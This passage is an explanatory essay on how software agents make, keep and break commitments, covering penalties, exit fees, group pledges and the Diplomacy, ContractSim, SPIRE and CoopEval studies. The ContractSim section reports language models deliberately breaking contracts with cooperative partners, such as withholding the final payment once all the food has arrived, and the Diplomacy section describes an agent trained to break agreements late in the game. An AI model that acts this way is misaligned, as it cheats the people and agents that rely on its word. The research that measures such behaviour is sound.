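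The guarantee also depends on which deals are possible. If A and B can divide the 6 points in any way, one efficient outcome gives A everything and another gives B everything. Each player's lowest efficient payoff is then 0, less than the 1 they get without a deal. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that the guarantee can't be raised in general. Whenever the players' interests partly conflict, some beliefs would lead them to get no more than the guaranteed amount, even if their programs can renegotiate repeatedly.

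## Keeping, breaking and buying out of commitments

Suppose A and B have settled on 3 points each, and each has committed to checking the other's report. Once A has done its check, B gets 3 points by keeping its commitment and 5 by breaking it. B's commitment is worth accepting only if something outweighs the 2 extra points B would get by breaking it.

### The smallest penalty that works

As with the payment contracts between reinforcement learners, a penalty above 2 points is enough to stop B if somebody notices every breach.

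If a breach comes to light only with probability p, B expects 5 − pF from it, where F is the penalty. B does better to keep its commitment if this is less than 3, which means

F > 2/p

| Share of breaches that come to light | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| All | 2 |
| Half | 4 |
| One in five | 10 |
| One in ten | 20 |

The penalty must be larger still if the marketplace sometimes penalises honest agents by mistake. If it does so with probability w, the penalty must exceed 2/(p − w). For example, if the marketplace catches half of all breaches but wrongly penalises one honest check in ten, the penalty must exceed 5. An honest agent then loses about half a point per deal on average, which leaves B with about 2.5, still better than the 1 it gets without a deal. If honest agents are as likely to be penalised as cheats, no penalty will deter cheating.

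A penalty large enough to deter B may be too small to compensate A fully. A gets 3 points if B does the check and 0 if it doesn't, so A needs 3 points in compensation to be as well off as it expected. B usually gains 2 points by skipping the check, so a penalty of 2.5 points, paid to A, is enough to deter it. But if B's server crashes and it can't do the check, the penalty leaves A half a point short.

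### Getting the penalty paid

An agent may have nothing to pay with, or may disappear. A deposit deals with both problems. B hands the marketplace more than 2/p points before A starts work, and gets them back after doing its check. But B can't use the points in the meantime, and both agents have to trust whoever holds them.

Software can also carry out the transfer by itself, as it did with the coded contracts in CT-Bench, so nobody has to chase the debtor. But software can move money or game chips far more easily than it can check whether B read A's figures carefully. For work like that, automatic execution helps collect a penalty but doesn't help detect a breach.

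The prospect of further deals can replace a penalty. Suppose A and B meet every night, and each will stop cooperating for good if the other breaches. Let δ be how much B values the next night's payoff relative to tonight's. If B always keeps its word, it gets 3 every night. If it breaches, it gets 5 tonight and 1 on every later night. Keeping its word is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/2

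δ can also stand for the chance that there will be another meeting, so B needs at least an even chance of dealing with A again. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, prove a general version of this result for contracts. It assumes that every violation is certain to become public and that the relationship has no known last night. If both agents know which night is the last, neither has any future cooperation to lose by cheating that night.

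Reputation extends the same deterrent to agents that will never meet each other again. Suppose B deals with a new partner every night, and once B has cheated, each later partner has heard about it with probability h. Partners who have heard refuse to help, so B gets 1. The others help, and B can cheat them for 5. B does at least as well by staying honest only if

h × δ ≥ 1/2

If δ is 0.9, B does better to go on cheating unless at least 56% of later partners know what it did. If fewer than half know, this is true however patient B is. An agent that can start again under a new name can reduce h, the share of later partners who know, to zero.

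#### Sanctions in Diplomacy

János Kramár and colleagues studied such sanctions before language-model agents became common, in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022). In Diplomacy, players compete for territory in Europe, reveal their moves simultaneously, and may break any agreement. The researchers let pairs of agents agree on contracts that restricted each agent's moves in the coming turn. Agents that could make these contracts beat agents that couldn't negotiate.

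They then added agents that broke contracts. One kind chose its moves as if it had never agreed to anything. A more calculating kind assumed its partner would keep the contract and chose the best reply to that. Agents that broke contracts gained an advantage over those that kept them.

Sanctions removed most of this advantage. Some agents stopped negotiating with anyone who had broken a contract with them. Others went further and chose moves that would hurt the offender for the rest of the game. The researchers also trained an agent to choose when to break contracts with these tougher opponents. It broke them mostly late in the game, when its victims could no longer do much about it, and kept a slight advantage.

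### When a commitment holds too well

A very large penalty also causes a problem, because it can stop an agent from breaking a commitment even when breaking it would raise the owners' total payoff. Suppose a stranger offers B an urgent job that would bring B's owner's payoff to 10 if B skips A's check. If B keeps its commitment, the owners get 3 each, or 6 in total. If B takes the job, A's owner gets nothing, but the total is 10. With a penalty of 20, B turns the job down, and the total is 4 points lower than it could have been.

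If B can instead leave openly by paying A 3 points, A's owner still gets 3 and B's owner gets 7. Because the fee equals A's loss, B will leave only when that raises the total. It won't leave just to save itself the work, since it would end up with 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 it gets by staying. The marketplace can keep the heavy penalty for agents that skip the check in secret.

The agents could also try to list the exceptions in advance, for example by excusing B if it gets an offer above a certain amount. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, call these *contingency contracts* and give three reasons why they often don't work well:

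- The agents or their owners may not know everything that could happen.
- The list becomes unmanageable when many events matter, especially if they matter in combination.
- If only B can see the outside offer, B can lie about it.

Real contracts are therefore usually *incomplete*. Sajja and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. The terms may allow several courses of action, or events may make the terms impossible to satisfy, so that nobody knows what the parties should do next.

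### Paying a set fee to leave

*Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* (Sandholm and Lesser, 1996) proposed *levelled commitment contracts*, which either side can leave at any time by paying the other a fee. The agents set each side's fee when they sign. The contract doesn't need to list exceptions, and nobody has to verify why an agent left. The size of the fee determines how strongly the contract binds, from hardly at all when the fee is zero to completely when it is high enough.

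Both sides can gain from a binding contract. For example, a client needs one job done, and a supplier has room for one job. The client will later hear from another supplier, whose price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The supplier will later hear from another client, whose offer is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $80. On average, the client would pay $50 elsewhere and the supplier would earn $40, so a binding contract at $45 makes each of them $5 better off.

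Suppose the client and supplier sign a contract at $46. The client pays a $6 fee if it leaves, and the supplier's fee is so high that it never leaves.

1. The client leaves if the outside price plus $6 is below $46, so if that price is below $40. This happens 40% of the time.
2. When it leaves, it pays $20 on average for the job and $6 for the exit, or $26 in total.
3. Its average cost is 0.4 × $26 + 0.6 × $46 = $38.
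4. The supplier gets $46 if the client stays. If the client leaves, it gets the $6 fee and $40 on average from elsewhere, which again makes $46.

Compared with the binding contract, the client saves $7 and the supplier earns $1 more. Both gain because the client can accept cheap outside offers that it would otherwise have had to refuse.

The fee in this example follows the construction in Sandholm and Lesser's proof. They show that a levelled contract can improve on any binding one for both sides if the supplier's outside offers have an upper limit and there is some chance that the client's outside price will fall below the supplier's average outside offer. A matching result covers the case where the supplier may want to leave.

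#### Deals that a binding contract can't make

Levelled contracts can also make a deal possible when no binding price would suit both sides. In Sandholm and Lesser's example, the client's outside price is between $0 and $100 and the supplier's outside offer is between $0 and $110. The client won't sign a binding contract above $50, and the supplier won't sign one below $55. But both gain from a contract at $52.50 that the client can leave for $30 and the supplier for $20, with the supplier deciding first whether to leave.

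| Arrangement | Client's average cost | Supplier's average income |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | $50.0 | $55.0 |
| Levelled contract | $45.8 | $61.7 |
| Levelled contract, if the supplier never waited for the client to leave | $43.2 | $60.9 |

#### Waiting for the other side to leave

The last row of the table shows the cost of a tactic that Sandholm and Lesser analyse. A supplier that would prefer to leave the contract has a reason to wait, because if the client leaves first, the supplier avoids its own fee and collects the client's.

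Suppose the supplier has an outside offer of $80. If it leaves, it pays a $20 fee and keeps $60. If it stays, there is a 22.5% chance that the client will leave, in which case the supplier gets the $80 plus the client's $30 fee. Otherwise it gets the contract price of $52.50. Staying is worth an average of about $65, so the supplier stays. If it decided honestly, by comparing the offer with the price plus its own fee, it would leave for any offer above $72.50. Instead, it leaves only for offers above about $87.

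This earns the supplier slightly more but costs the client $2.60, so together they lose about $1.90. When both have to decide at the same time, each can wait for the other, and they may end up keeping a contract neither wants.

The freedom to respond to new information therefore doesn't obviously help. Sandholm and Lesser illustrate how it can hurt with a prisoner's dilemma that has the same payoffs as the report-checking game. Players who can't tell which button means "cooperate" press at random and earn an average total of 4.5, while players who can read the labels both defect and earn a total of 2. Levelled contracts still do better in the cases Sandholm and Lesser analyse, even though the parties wait strategically.

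Their calculations assume that each side knows how likely the other's various outside offers are, and that an agent that leaves will pay the fee. Levelled contracts make it less burdensome to hold an agent to its word, but someone still has to enforce payment.

### Negotiating with several sellers at once

An agent that can buy its way out of a deal can accept a reasonable offer early and keep looking for a better one. *Reasoning about commitments in multiple concurrent negotiations*, by Nguyen and Jennings, describes a buyer that does this while bargaining with up to 30 sellers before a deadline. Either side can leave a provisional deal for a fee, which is a percentage of what the deal is worth to the buyer. The percentage rises steadily until the deadline, because a late departure leaves the other side less time to find a replacement.

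In one example, the fee for leaving a deal starts at 10% of the deal's value and rises to 20%. The buyer agrees to a deal worth 0.21 at time 2, with a deadline at time 6. At time 3, another seller offers 0.23. Leaving would cost 0.21 × 12.5%, or about 0.026, so the new offer would have to be worth more than about 0.236 to justify switching, and the buyer stays with the first seller.

At time 4, that seller leaves and pays 0.0315. At time 5, the buyer has an offer worth 0.40 and predicts that the best next offer from anyone else will be worth 0.391. It divides 0.40 by 0.391 and multiplies the result by 5/6, the share of its time that has passed. This gives 0.85, which is above the threshold of 0.8 in this example, so the buyer accepts. Because that share grows as the deadline approaches, the buyer demands less over time.

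Nguyen and Jennings ran 1,000 simulated negotiations in each setting. Loyal sellers never left a deal, while "loose" sellers left whenever they found a better one.

| | Fee of 5% | Fee of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Deals closed with loose sellers | 97% | 84% |
| Buyer's average payoff with loose sellers | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Buyer's average payoff with loyal sellers | 0.63 | 0.40 |

A high fee kept the buyer in its early deals, which tended to be poor. If a loose seller left, the buyer often had too little time to replace it. At the highest fee, the buyer still did better with loose sellers than with loyal ones, because loose sellers paid the buyer the fee when they left.

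The experiment measured only the buyer's payoff, so these results don't show which fee is best for a marketplace. The evidence on patience is also unclear. In the results, a buyer that held out for good offers got better deals than a greedier buyer and closed at least as many. But the paper concludes that buyers should be greedier if they want to close more deals.

### Asking the creditor for release

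B could also ask A to release it from the commitment. In the urgent job example, B gains 7 points by leaving and A loses 3, so any payment from B to A between 3 and 7 points would leave neither worse off. But A can now demand nearly all of B's gain, and the stranger may hire someone else before the two agree. A fee fixed in advance avoids this second round of bargaining.

Chennells and Michael (2022), in *Breaking the right way*, ask how people get out of commitments such as a walk in the park, where they wouldn't usually pay each other for release. In their example, James has agreed to go for a walk with his friend Giulia, but that morning he would rather stay at home with someone he met the night before. In another version, he finds a leaking pipe, which he could fix later but would like to fix now.

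Chennells and Michael use the term *simple view* for the idea that James may drop the commitment whenever Giulia agrees to release him. They trace this view to philosophical theories that explain how commitments arise but give little account of how they end. Margaret Gilbert, for instance, holds that people who are jointly committed can end the commitment only together, unless they have some special understanding. From this James can work out whose agreement he needs, but not whether he ought to ask for it. Asking and refusing can both be awkward, and James can't ask at all if he has lost his phone.

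Chennells and Michael propose that people use *virtual bargaining*, an imaginary negotiation with the other person. James imagines how Giulia would feel about his reason for calling off the walk and how she would treat him afterwards. The resulting feeling pushes him either to go or to cancel. The proposal explains why fixing a leaking pipe might seem a better excuse than having a pleasant breakfast, even if James wants to do both equally.

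This account describes how people decide but doesn't show that they decide well. When James imagines Giulia's answer, he may be biased in his own favor. Two software agents that are both online have less need to imagine an answer, since one can ask the other and get a reply in seconds. An agent that can't reach its creditor might still imagine the creditor's answer, and leave the commitment only if it has good evidence that the creditor would have agreed.

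### ContractSim: catering contracts that nobody enforces

Sajja and colleagues built ContractSim to test whether language models keep contracts they could profitably break. A customer and a caterer first negotiate a contract in ordinary language, then carry it out over eleven weeks. The customer decides how much to pay each odd-numbered week, and the caterer buys ingredients and cooks each even-numbered week.

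The customer has $200 and needs at least one pizza, one pasta and one soup in every cooking week. Its payoff is the money it has left plus the value of the food it receives. The caterer's payoff is what it receives minus what it spends on ingredients. In the hardest conditions, ingredient prices fluctuate, as little as half an order may arrive, and up to two units of each ingredient spoil between weeks. Only the caterer can see these problems, but each side can see what the other pays or delivers.

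Once they have signed, the two agents can't talk or renegotiate, so the caterer can't ask for release when its costs rise. Nobody punishes a breach. The models were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol, all set to high reasoning and told to maximise their own payoff.

#### What the models signed

The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. In four of the six sets of conditions, all nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. In the two sets with the most uncertainty, seven and three pairings did. A simple negotiating program that started with high demands and gradually lowered them generally reached better contracts than the models.

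Four kinds of clause could have helped with the uncertainty. One let the caterer substitute a dish of equal value, another let the customer deduct the value of missing food, a third carried a shortfall over to the following cooking week, and a stricter fourth ended the deal after any violation. The models added such clauses only when their instructions suggested it, and even then the contracts became only slightly more complete and no easier to keep.

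#### A partner that keeps its word until the other doesn't

To test whether models keep contracts, Sajja and colleagues needed a partner with known behaviour. Their *conditional complier* works as follows:

1. It considers only plans that would satisfy the contract with a probability of at least 95%, assuming that the other side does its part. If none qualifies, it picks the most reliable one.
2. Among the plans that qualify, it follows the one with the highest payoff for itself.
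3. If it sees the other side violate the contract, it stops paying or delivering for good.

The 95% standard resembles the promises of Durfee and Singh's robot, since a caterer can fall short through bad luck alone. After a violation, stopping is a best reply to a partner that has also stopped, because a caterer that buys ingredients for a customer who won't pay only loses money.

The condition protects the complier well but not completely. A caterer that delivered nothing made $145 on average from a customer that kept paying regardless, while an honest caterer made $50. From a conditional complier, the dishonest caterer made $56 and the honest one $49. The customer has to pay before it can see whether any food will arrive, so a dishonest caterer can always take the first payment.

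#### How often the models broke contracts

The researchers wrote 180 contracts for this stage, so that the models' own bad deals wouldn't affect the results. The table shows how often each model was the first to violate the contract when its partner was a conditional complier. The last row shows how a conditional complier did in the same position.

| Model | Broke contract as customer | Customer's payoff | Broke contract as caterer | Caterer's payoff |
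|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 347 | 42% | 54 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 356 | 16% | 41 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 90% | 366 | 29% | 55 |
| Conditional complier | 0% | 344 | 3% | 49 |

The models cheated a cooperative partner in 16% to 90% of games. GPT-5.6-Sol usually cheated as a customer, by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. In one game as a caterer, Claude Opus 5 delivered everything it owed until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, then deliberately stopped.

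Difficult terms don't explain these rates. The models broke contracts about as often when an honest caterer had a 95% chance of fulfilling them as when it had a 55% chance. Adding clauses also made little difference. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the agents' written reasoning and classified nearly 94% of the customers' violations as deliberate, but only 56% of the caterers'. It attributed the rest to bad planning or misread terms. A customer only has to decide whether to pay, while a caterer can also fail by running out of tomatoes. The labels are preliminary, but they fit the payoffs. As a caterer, Gemini broke contracts and still earned less than the conditional complier.

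The models were better at protecting themselves. In at least 89% of the relevant games, the models stopped cooperating when their partner cheated from the start. GPT-5.6-Sol lost nothing as a caterer against a customer that never paid. Claude Opus 5 lost nearly $20 before it stopped cooperating, compared with $28 for a caterer that follows its contract without retaliating.

#### Why the last payment is hard to protect

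Sajja and colleagues' theory helps explain why a customer would cheat at the end. A conditional complier can punish an early breach by withholding later deliveries, but after the last delivery it has nothing left to withhold. A caterer that could foresee the breach might refuse to sign, but only if the breach would leave it worse off than having no contract, and losing one payment out of six may not do that.

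The same gap exists in the report-checking game. Suppose B always skips the last few pages, so that A gets 2 points instead of 3. Even if A knows this beforehand, it prefers the deal to the 1 point it gets without one. Preventing such a small, late breach requires a penalty or the prospect of future deals, because neither A's foresight nor its power to stop helping is enough.

#### Telling the models to keep their contracts

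In further runs, Sajja and colleagues added a sentence to the models' instructions. In some runs, they told the models not to be the first to violate the contract and to plan ahead so that they wouldn't be forced to. In others, they told the models that the game was repeated and that a violation might lose them future contracts with the same partner. With such additions, the models broke 2.8% to 13.1% of contracts. Advice to plan for several possible outcomes had no significant effect.

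Sajja and colleagues describe the sentence about repeated dealings as an institutional incentive, but the game didn't repeat and no future contract was at stake. The result shows that these models respond strongly to being told that breach has consequences, but not how they would behave once they had learned whether the consequences were real.

Keeping contracts also cost the models money. With both additions, their payoffs as customers fell towards the conditional complier's level, which suggests that much of their earlier advantage came from cheating. Gemini stayed above that level as a customer only because it continued to break some contracts. As caterers, the models earned much less than the conditional complier. A cautious caterer that buys spare ingredients to be sure of delivering will spend more than one that plans efficiently.

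An owner who cares only about profit therefore has a reason to leave out the extra sentence, just as either owner in the report-checking game gains by giving its agent selfish instructions. The marketplace is better placed to change this. In ContractSim both sides can see every payment and delivery, so a violation is easy to prove. If the customer had to deposit the final payment before the last delivery, and software released it to the caterer when the food arrived, the customer could no longer keep both the food and the money.

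## Group commitments and what each member gains

Some deals only work if several agents join. Suppose five agents, A to E, can each put 10 points into a fund. The fund doubles, and all five share it equally, including any that put in nothing. Each contribution of 10 points therefore gives every agent 4 points.

| Agents that pay | Gain for each payer | Gain for each non-payer | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
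| 1 | −6 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 | 20 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 30 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 40 |
| 5 | 10 | – | 50 |

An agent ends up 6 points better off by not contributing, whatever the others do, so selfish agents contribute nothing and gain nothing. If only two agents, A and B, make a deal that binds them to contribute, each loses 2 points, and the other three gain 8 each without contributing. At least three agents have to be bound before any contributor gains.

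### Three ways to bind a group

The simplest way to make a group commitment is with many pairwise commitments. Each of the five agents, A to E, owes its payment separately to each of the other four, which makes twenty commitments. B can release A from what A owes B, but A still owes C, D and E.

A *joint commitment*, in Margaret Gilbert's sense, is one that the members can normally end only together. If the five agents are jointly committed to paying, B can't release A from any part of the commitment.

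A group can also owe something as a single body. Heim (2015), in *Commitments in Groups and Commitments of Groups*, gives the example of friends who order a large pizza. In the notation for commitments, they create two kinds of debt:

- C(group, restaurant, pizza is served, whole bill is paid)
- C(member, other members, pizza is served, fair share is paid)

When friends split a restaurant bill, each owes her share to the others, while the group owes the full bill to the restaurant. If one friend pays too little, the others can complain to her, but the waiter can't as long as he gets the full amount. She also can't settle her part by handing him five dollars, because she never had a separate debt to the restaurant. Similarly, if a construction crew builds a shed that collapses, a worker can't keep his share of the fee on the grounds that his own work was sound.

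The group and its members can also fail separately. In another of Heim's examples, four friends watching television agree to go to the store when the show ends. If nobody gets up, the group has failed, but no one is more to blame than anyone else. If three go and the fourth stays behind, he has failed the others, who can still say "we went to the store".

Heim's rule about the bill is less convincing when the group can't pay. If three of the friends slip out, the waiter will probably ask the fourth for all the money. Someone who hires a team of software agents also risks not getting paid, since a team with no funds can't pay compensation. The client needs to know beforehand which member or owner will be liable for the team's debts.

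### What ties the members together

Philosophers disagree about whether acting together already creates obligations. Roth discusses an example of Gilbert's in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments* (2004). Jack and Sue are out walking together, and Jack speeds up until Sue can't keep pace. Sue is entitled to complain to him. A passer-by might also criticise Jack, but Jack could tell the passer-by to mind his own business. Roth concludes that Jack has a commitment to Sue in particular, and she has one to him.

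Michael Bratman explains acting together through interlocking individual intentions. When Jack and Sue walk together, roughly, each intends that they walk together. Each also means to do it partly because of the other's intention and in a way that fits the other's plans, and both know all this. Bratman thinks people who act together usually owe each other something, but that the obligation comes from the assurances they gave each other and isn't part of what acting together is.

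Roth objects that accounts built from individual intentions make two people planning a walk sound as though they were "negotiating an end to hostilities". One says she will go if the other will, and he replies that he will go since she is willing. The objection is fair for friends, but the description fits agents with different owners rather well. Such agents have reason to be wary, and by exchanging explicit conditions, each learns what it is owed.

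Roth also argues that each participant in a shared activity is personally committed to it. Suppose someone says "we intend to drive to Vegas", knows that his only companion can't drive, and insists that he won't drive either. His plans are incoherent, which suggests that the shared intention is also his own. By contrast, a professor can say without contradiction that her department intends to hire someone and that she will try to prevent it, because the department exists independently of that plan and can tolerate dissent. So a client shouldn't assume that every member of a standing organisation intends to help keep its promises.

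The joint persistent goal of Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, described earlier, is less strict than Gilbert's joint commitment. If C discovers that the fund has closed, C can stop under a joint persistent goal as long as it tells the others. On Gilbert's account, C also needs their agreement, unless they had already allowed for such a case.

The duty to tell protects partners from wasting effort on a hopeless plan. It is less useful against an agent that leaves because it gains by leaving. If the other four have already contributed when C announces that it no longer sees a reason to, the warning comes too late to help them. C gains 16 and the others gain 6 each, whereas all five would have gained 10 each if C had contributed.

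### How many agents a pledge should require

Suppose a marketplace can enforce this pledge: "I will pay 10 if all five of us sign." If everyone signs, each agent gains 10. If any agent refuses, nobody owes anything, and since nobody would pay voluntarily, all get 0. The pledge works like the form that A and B could both sign in the report-checking game. Signing can't make A worse off, and it earns A 10 points if the other four sign, so A has a reason to sign even if it doesn't care about the others.

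A pledge that takes effect once three agents have signed gives A quite different incentives.

| Other agents that sign | A's gain if it signs | A's gain if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 |

A now benefits from signing only if exactly two others sign. If only the required three agents sign, they gain 2 each while the two outsiders gain 12 each. The members still do better than they would with no pledge, so they have no reason to withdraw, but each would rather be an outsider. The total gain is 30 instead of 50.

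The agents may also fail to agree on who stays out. If all five sign independently with the same probability, the only equilibrium in which any of them sign has each signing about 31% of the time. Three or more then sign in only about 18% of cases, and the average gain is about 1.1 points.

The five-member pledge avoids this, but gives every agent a veto. If E has no use for its share of the fund, it will refuse, even though the other four could have gained 6 each without it. E might also refuse just to be paid for signing. A to D could plan to fall back on the three-member pledge if E refuses, but if E expects this, it gets at least 12 by refusing instead of 10 by signing. The five-member pledge therefore works best if the agents can rule out a second attempt.

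Simulations give some support to membership thresholds. In *Evolution of Commitment and Level of Participation in Public Goods Games*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts modelled groups whose members imitate successful strategies, and found that prior commitments with a minimum level of participation lead agents to cooperate. Some evidence also comes from a 1994 experiment with people by Chen and Komorita, described in *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020). Group members could make a pledge before deciding what to contribute, and pledges raised cooperation by an amount that depended on how binding they were.

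### SPIRE: teams whose members may leave a task

A group that holds its members to every task may lose good opportunities. Grosz, Kraus and colleagues studied this in *The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation* (2002) using SPIRE, a simulation in which agents could break their commitments to a team.

In most of the experiments, a team of 60 agents worked for 52 simulated weeks. Each week, a scheduler assigned them tasks worth between 5 and 100 points. Randomly chosen agents then received outside offers that conflicted with their team tasks, about ten per agent per week. Even the lowest offer was worth 100 points, as much as the most valuable team task.

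An agent that took an outside offer had to drop its task. If a teammate was free, it took over the task and earned the points. Otherwise, nobody did it. Each dropped task also caused the team an extra loss, which was larger if there was no replacement. All the members shared this loss equally, so the agent that left kept all of its outside income but bore only a sixtieth of the loss.

#### Ranking and discounts

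Grosz and colleagues compared two policies for discouraging agents from dropping tasks. Both gave each agent a score based on the tasks it had dropped, and halved the effect of past drops every week.

Under the *ranking policy*, the agent with the best score received the ten most valuable tasks it could do, the next agent received the next ten, and so on. The scheduler assigned the remaining tasks at random. An agent lost 1 point for dropping a task that a teammate took over and 5 points for dropping one that nobody took over. An agent with a clean record that dropped one task of each kind would end the week at −6, and a week of good behaviour would then raise its score to −3.

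Under the *discount policy*, the scheduler assigned every task at random but cut each agent's pay for ten of them. Each dropped task added about 1 to an agent's score, and higher scores were worse. An agent with a score of 2 kept about 92% of its pay for those ten tasks, one with a score of 5 kept 52%, and one with a score of 8 kept 12%. A second, usually smaller cut depended on the whole team's reputation.

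The discount policy made it easier for an agent to predict how much it would lose by leaving, because its reward didn't depend on how its teammates ranked. The policy could also penalize an unreliable agent that was the only one able to do a valuable task.

#### A private reason to be reliable

Agents could also value being reliable for its own sake. Grosz and colleagues represented this with "brownie points", a private record of how good a teammate the agent considered itself. An agent gained points for turning down an offer, with more points for a more lucrative offer, and lost points for dropping a task, with a larger loss for a more valuable task. The points could not be spent, but a separate setting determined how much they counted relative to income in the agent's decisions.

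Under the ranking policy, agents earned the most on average when they weighted brownie points at 10% and income at 90%. When they gave brownie points less weight, they left so often that the team's costs outweighed the extra outside income, and when they gave them more, they turned down too many good offers. A modest inner preference for reliability therefore raised the agents' own incomes, at least when every member had it.

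Under the discount policy, the best weight for brownie points was zero. The agents did best by counting an expected drop in next week's income at nearly six times its size, to allow for later weeks, compared with about two thirds of its size under the ranking policy. Grosz and colleagues suspect that brownie points added nothing because the agents could already predict the cost of leaving fairly accurately.

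Agents under the discount policy dropped fewer tasks, and their teams earned more from team work, but individual incomes tended to be somewhat higher under the ranking policy. That comparison is slightly biased against the discount policy because the simulation discarded the money it deducted and applied the cut for the team's reputation only under that policy.

Under the ranking policy, average individual income rose as outside offers went from 10% to 30% of the number of tasks, but fell at 50% and 75%. Leaving a team is much less harmful when someone else can step in, and no replacement was available for about 5% of offers at the 30% level, compared with 48% at the 75% level.

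#### How much free riders gained

Grosz and colleagues then mixed agents that valued reliability with agents that didn't. They expected the reliable agents to do better, but the free riders earned slightly more in every mixed team because they took more outside offers while their reliable teammates kept the shared costs down. Agents in all-reliable teams did better than agents in teams of only free riders. Owners choosing which type to build therefore face a prisoner's dilemma.

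Grosz and colleagues conclude that designers would have little incentive to build less responsible agents, because the free riders' advantage was small. This is plausible if redesigning an agent costs more than the advantage is worth, but less so if owners can change one number in a settings file, or if many of them copy whichever agent earned the most last month. The agents in these experiments didn't learn, so the results don't show how far such copying would spread.

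Charging the whole cost to the agent that leaves would remove the advantage, but Grosz and colleagues expect that agents would then almost never leave and individual incomes would drop considerably. They also mention experiments by Teague and Sonenberg in which penalties for leaving discouraged agents from joining team tasks.

### The cost of making an agreement

The pledge and the SPIRE teams take no time or money to set up. Real agreements take time to negotiate, and somebody may have to pay to enforce them. In *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013) used a model in which successful strategies spread through a population to study when an agent should take on that time and expense.

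Suppose an agent that helps loses 2 points and its partner gains 5, so two agents that help each other gain 3 each. A *proposer* offers an agreement, spends e points to set it up, helps if its partner accepts, and won't deal with a partner that refuses. A partner that accepts but doesn't help owes the proposer compensation. Two kinds of agent can exploit proposers. *Fake committers* accept and then don't help. *Commitment free riders* keep any agreement that someone else arranges, but never arrange one themselves and don't help without one.

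| | Partner is a proposer | Partner is a free rider |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposer's payoff** | 3 − e/2 | 3 − e |
| **Free rider's payoff** | 3 | 0 |

When two proposers meet, only one of them pays e, the cost of the agreement, so each pays half of it on average. A free rider always does better than the proposer it meets, but two free riders never reach an agreement, so they get nothing from each other. If the two types are equally common, proposers earn more overall as long as e is less than 2, which is two thirds of the gain from mutual help. Proposers earn more than equally common fake committers only if the compensation is more than 2 + 0.75e, roughly the cost of helping plus the cost of the agreement.

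In Han and colleagues' simulations, once compensation was high enough, raising it further made little difference. The set-up cost mattered more. When that cost was too high, free riders spread first, followed by agents that always refused.

Proposers can deal with this by insisting that the partner share the set-up cost. A free rider then has to contribute or go without an agreement. In the example, this raises the highest workable set-up cost from 2 to 6. Close to that limit, however, the set-up cost uses up nearly all of the two partners' combined gain of 6.

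Han and colleagues also compared agreements with punishing defectors afterwards without any agreement. When agreements took few resources to set up, they produced more cooperation than punishment did, and punishment had to be much harsher to match them. Another advantage of agreements was that only agents that had accepted one could be penalised. When agreements took many resources to set up, punishment worked better because it also reached the free riders.

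Similar results hold for larger groups. *Avoiding or restricting defectors in public goods games?* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2015) found that prior agreements with compensation led to substantial cooperation but couldn't keep defectors out completely. *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas* (Han, Santos and colleagues, 2015) suggests that recognising a partner's intentions can help when agreements are costly. An agent that can already predict what its partner will do may not need an agreement.

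#### When members have different jobs

Members of a group often need to do different things, and some roles bring larger gains than others. Ogbo and colleagues consider two firms that sell in the same market and can each invest in a more profitable or a less profitable technology. If both choose the same one, they compete more and earn less. Each firm prefers the more profitable technology, so an agreement has to compensate the firm that takes the other.

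Suppose two firms choose different technologies, one worth 6 and the other worth 2, and the firm that proposes the agreement pays 1 to arrange it. If the proposer takes the better technology and pays its partner 1.5, each ends up with 3.5. In a group of five firms, with enough demand for two to use the better technology, equal shares would be (2 × 6 + 3 × 2)/5 = 3.6 each before any set-up cost. Because every firm gets the same amount, they don't have to argue about who takes which technology. Ogbo and colleagues find that prior commitments matter most in groups where the best result needs a broad mix of roles.

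### Mediators and contracts in CoopEval

An agent can also join a group by delegating its decisions to a third party, called a *mediator*. The mediator publishes its rule beforehand, and its action can depend on which agents have delegated. For the five agents and their fund, the rule could be to pay 10 on behalf of each agent if all five delegate, and nothing otherwise. An agent that stays out then gets 0 instead of 10. This has the same effect as the five-member pledge, except that the mediator makes the payments itself, so no member can fail to pay.

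In April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues compared mediators with other ways of supporting cooperation in CoopEval. They used four games:

- The prisoner's dilemma.
- A public goods game for three players, in which contributions grow by half before the players share them.
- The Trust Game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.
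- The Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5 and the lower price wins a bonus at the other player's expense.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They were instructed to maximise their own points. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated much without any help, doing so about half the time in three of the games.

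Tewolde and colleagues then let the models play repeatedly with the same partner, see a new partner's past behaviour, use a mediator, or sign contracts that moved points between players. To choose a mediator or a contract, each player wrote a proposal and then voted for any proposals it approved of. Each player then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator, or whether to accept the winning contract.

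The table puts all the results on one scale, where 0% is what players get if everyone defects and 100% is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column shows what happened in a simulation where models that scored well became more common.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Same partner repeatedly | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with their past moves | 32% | Not measured |
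| New partners, with a fuller history | 23% | Not measured |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

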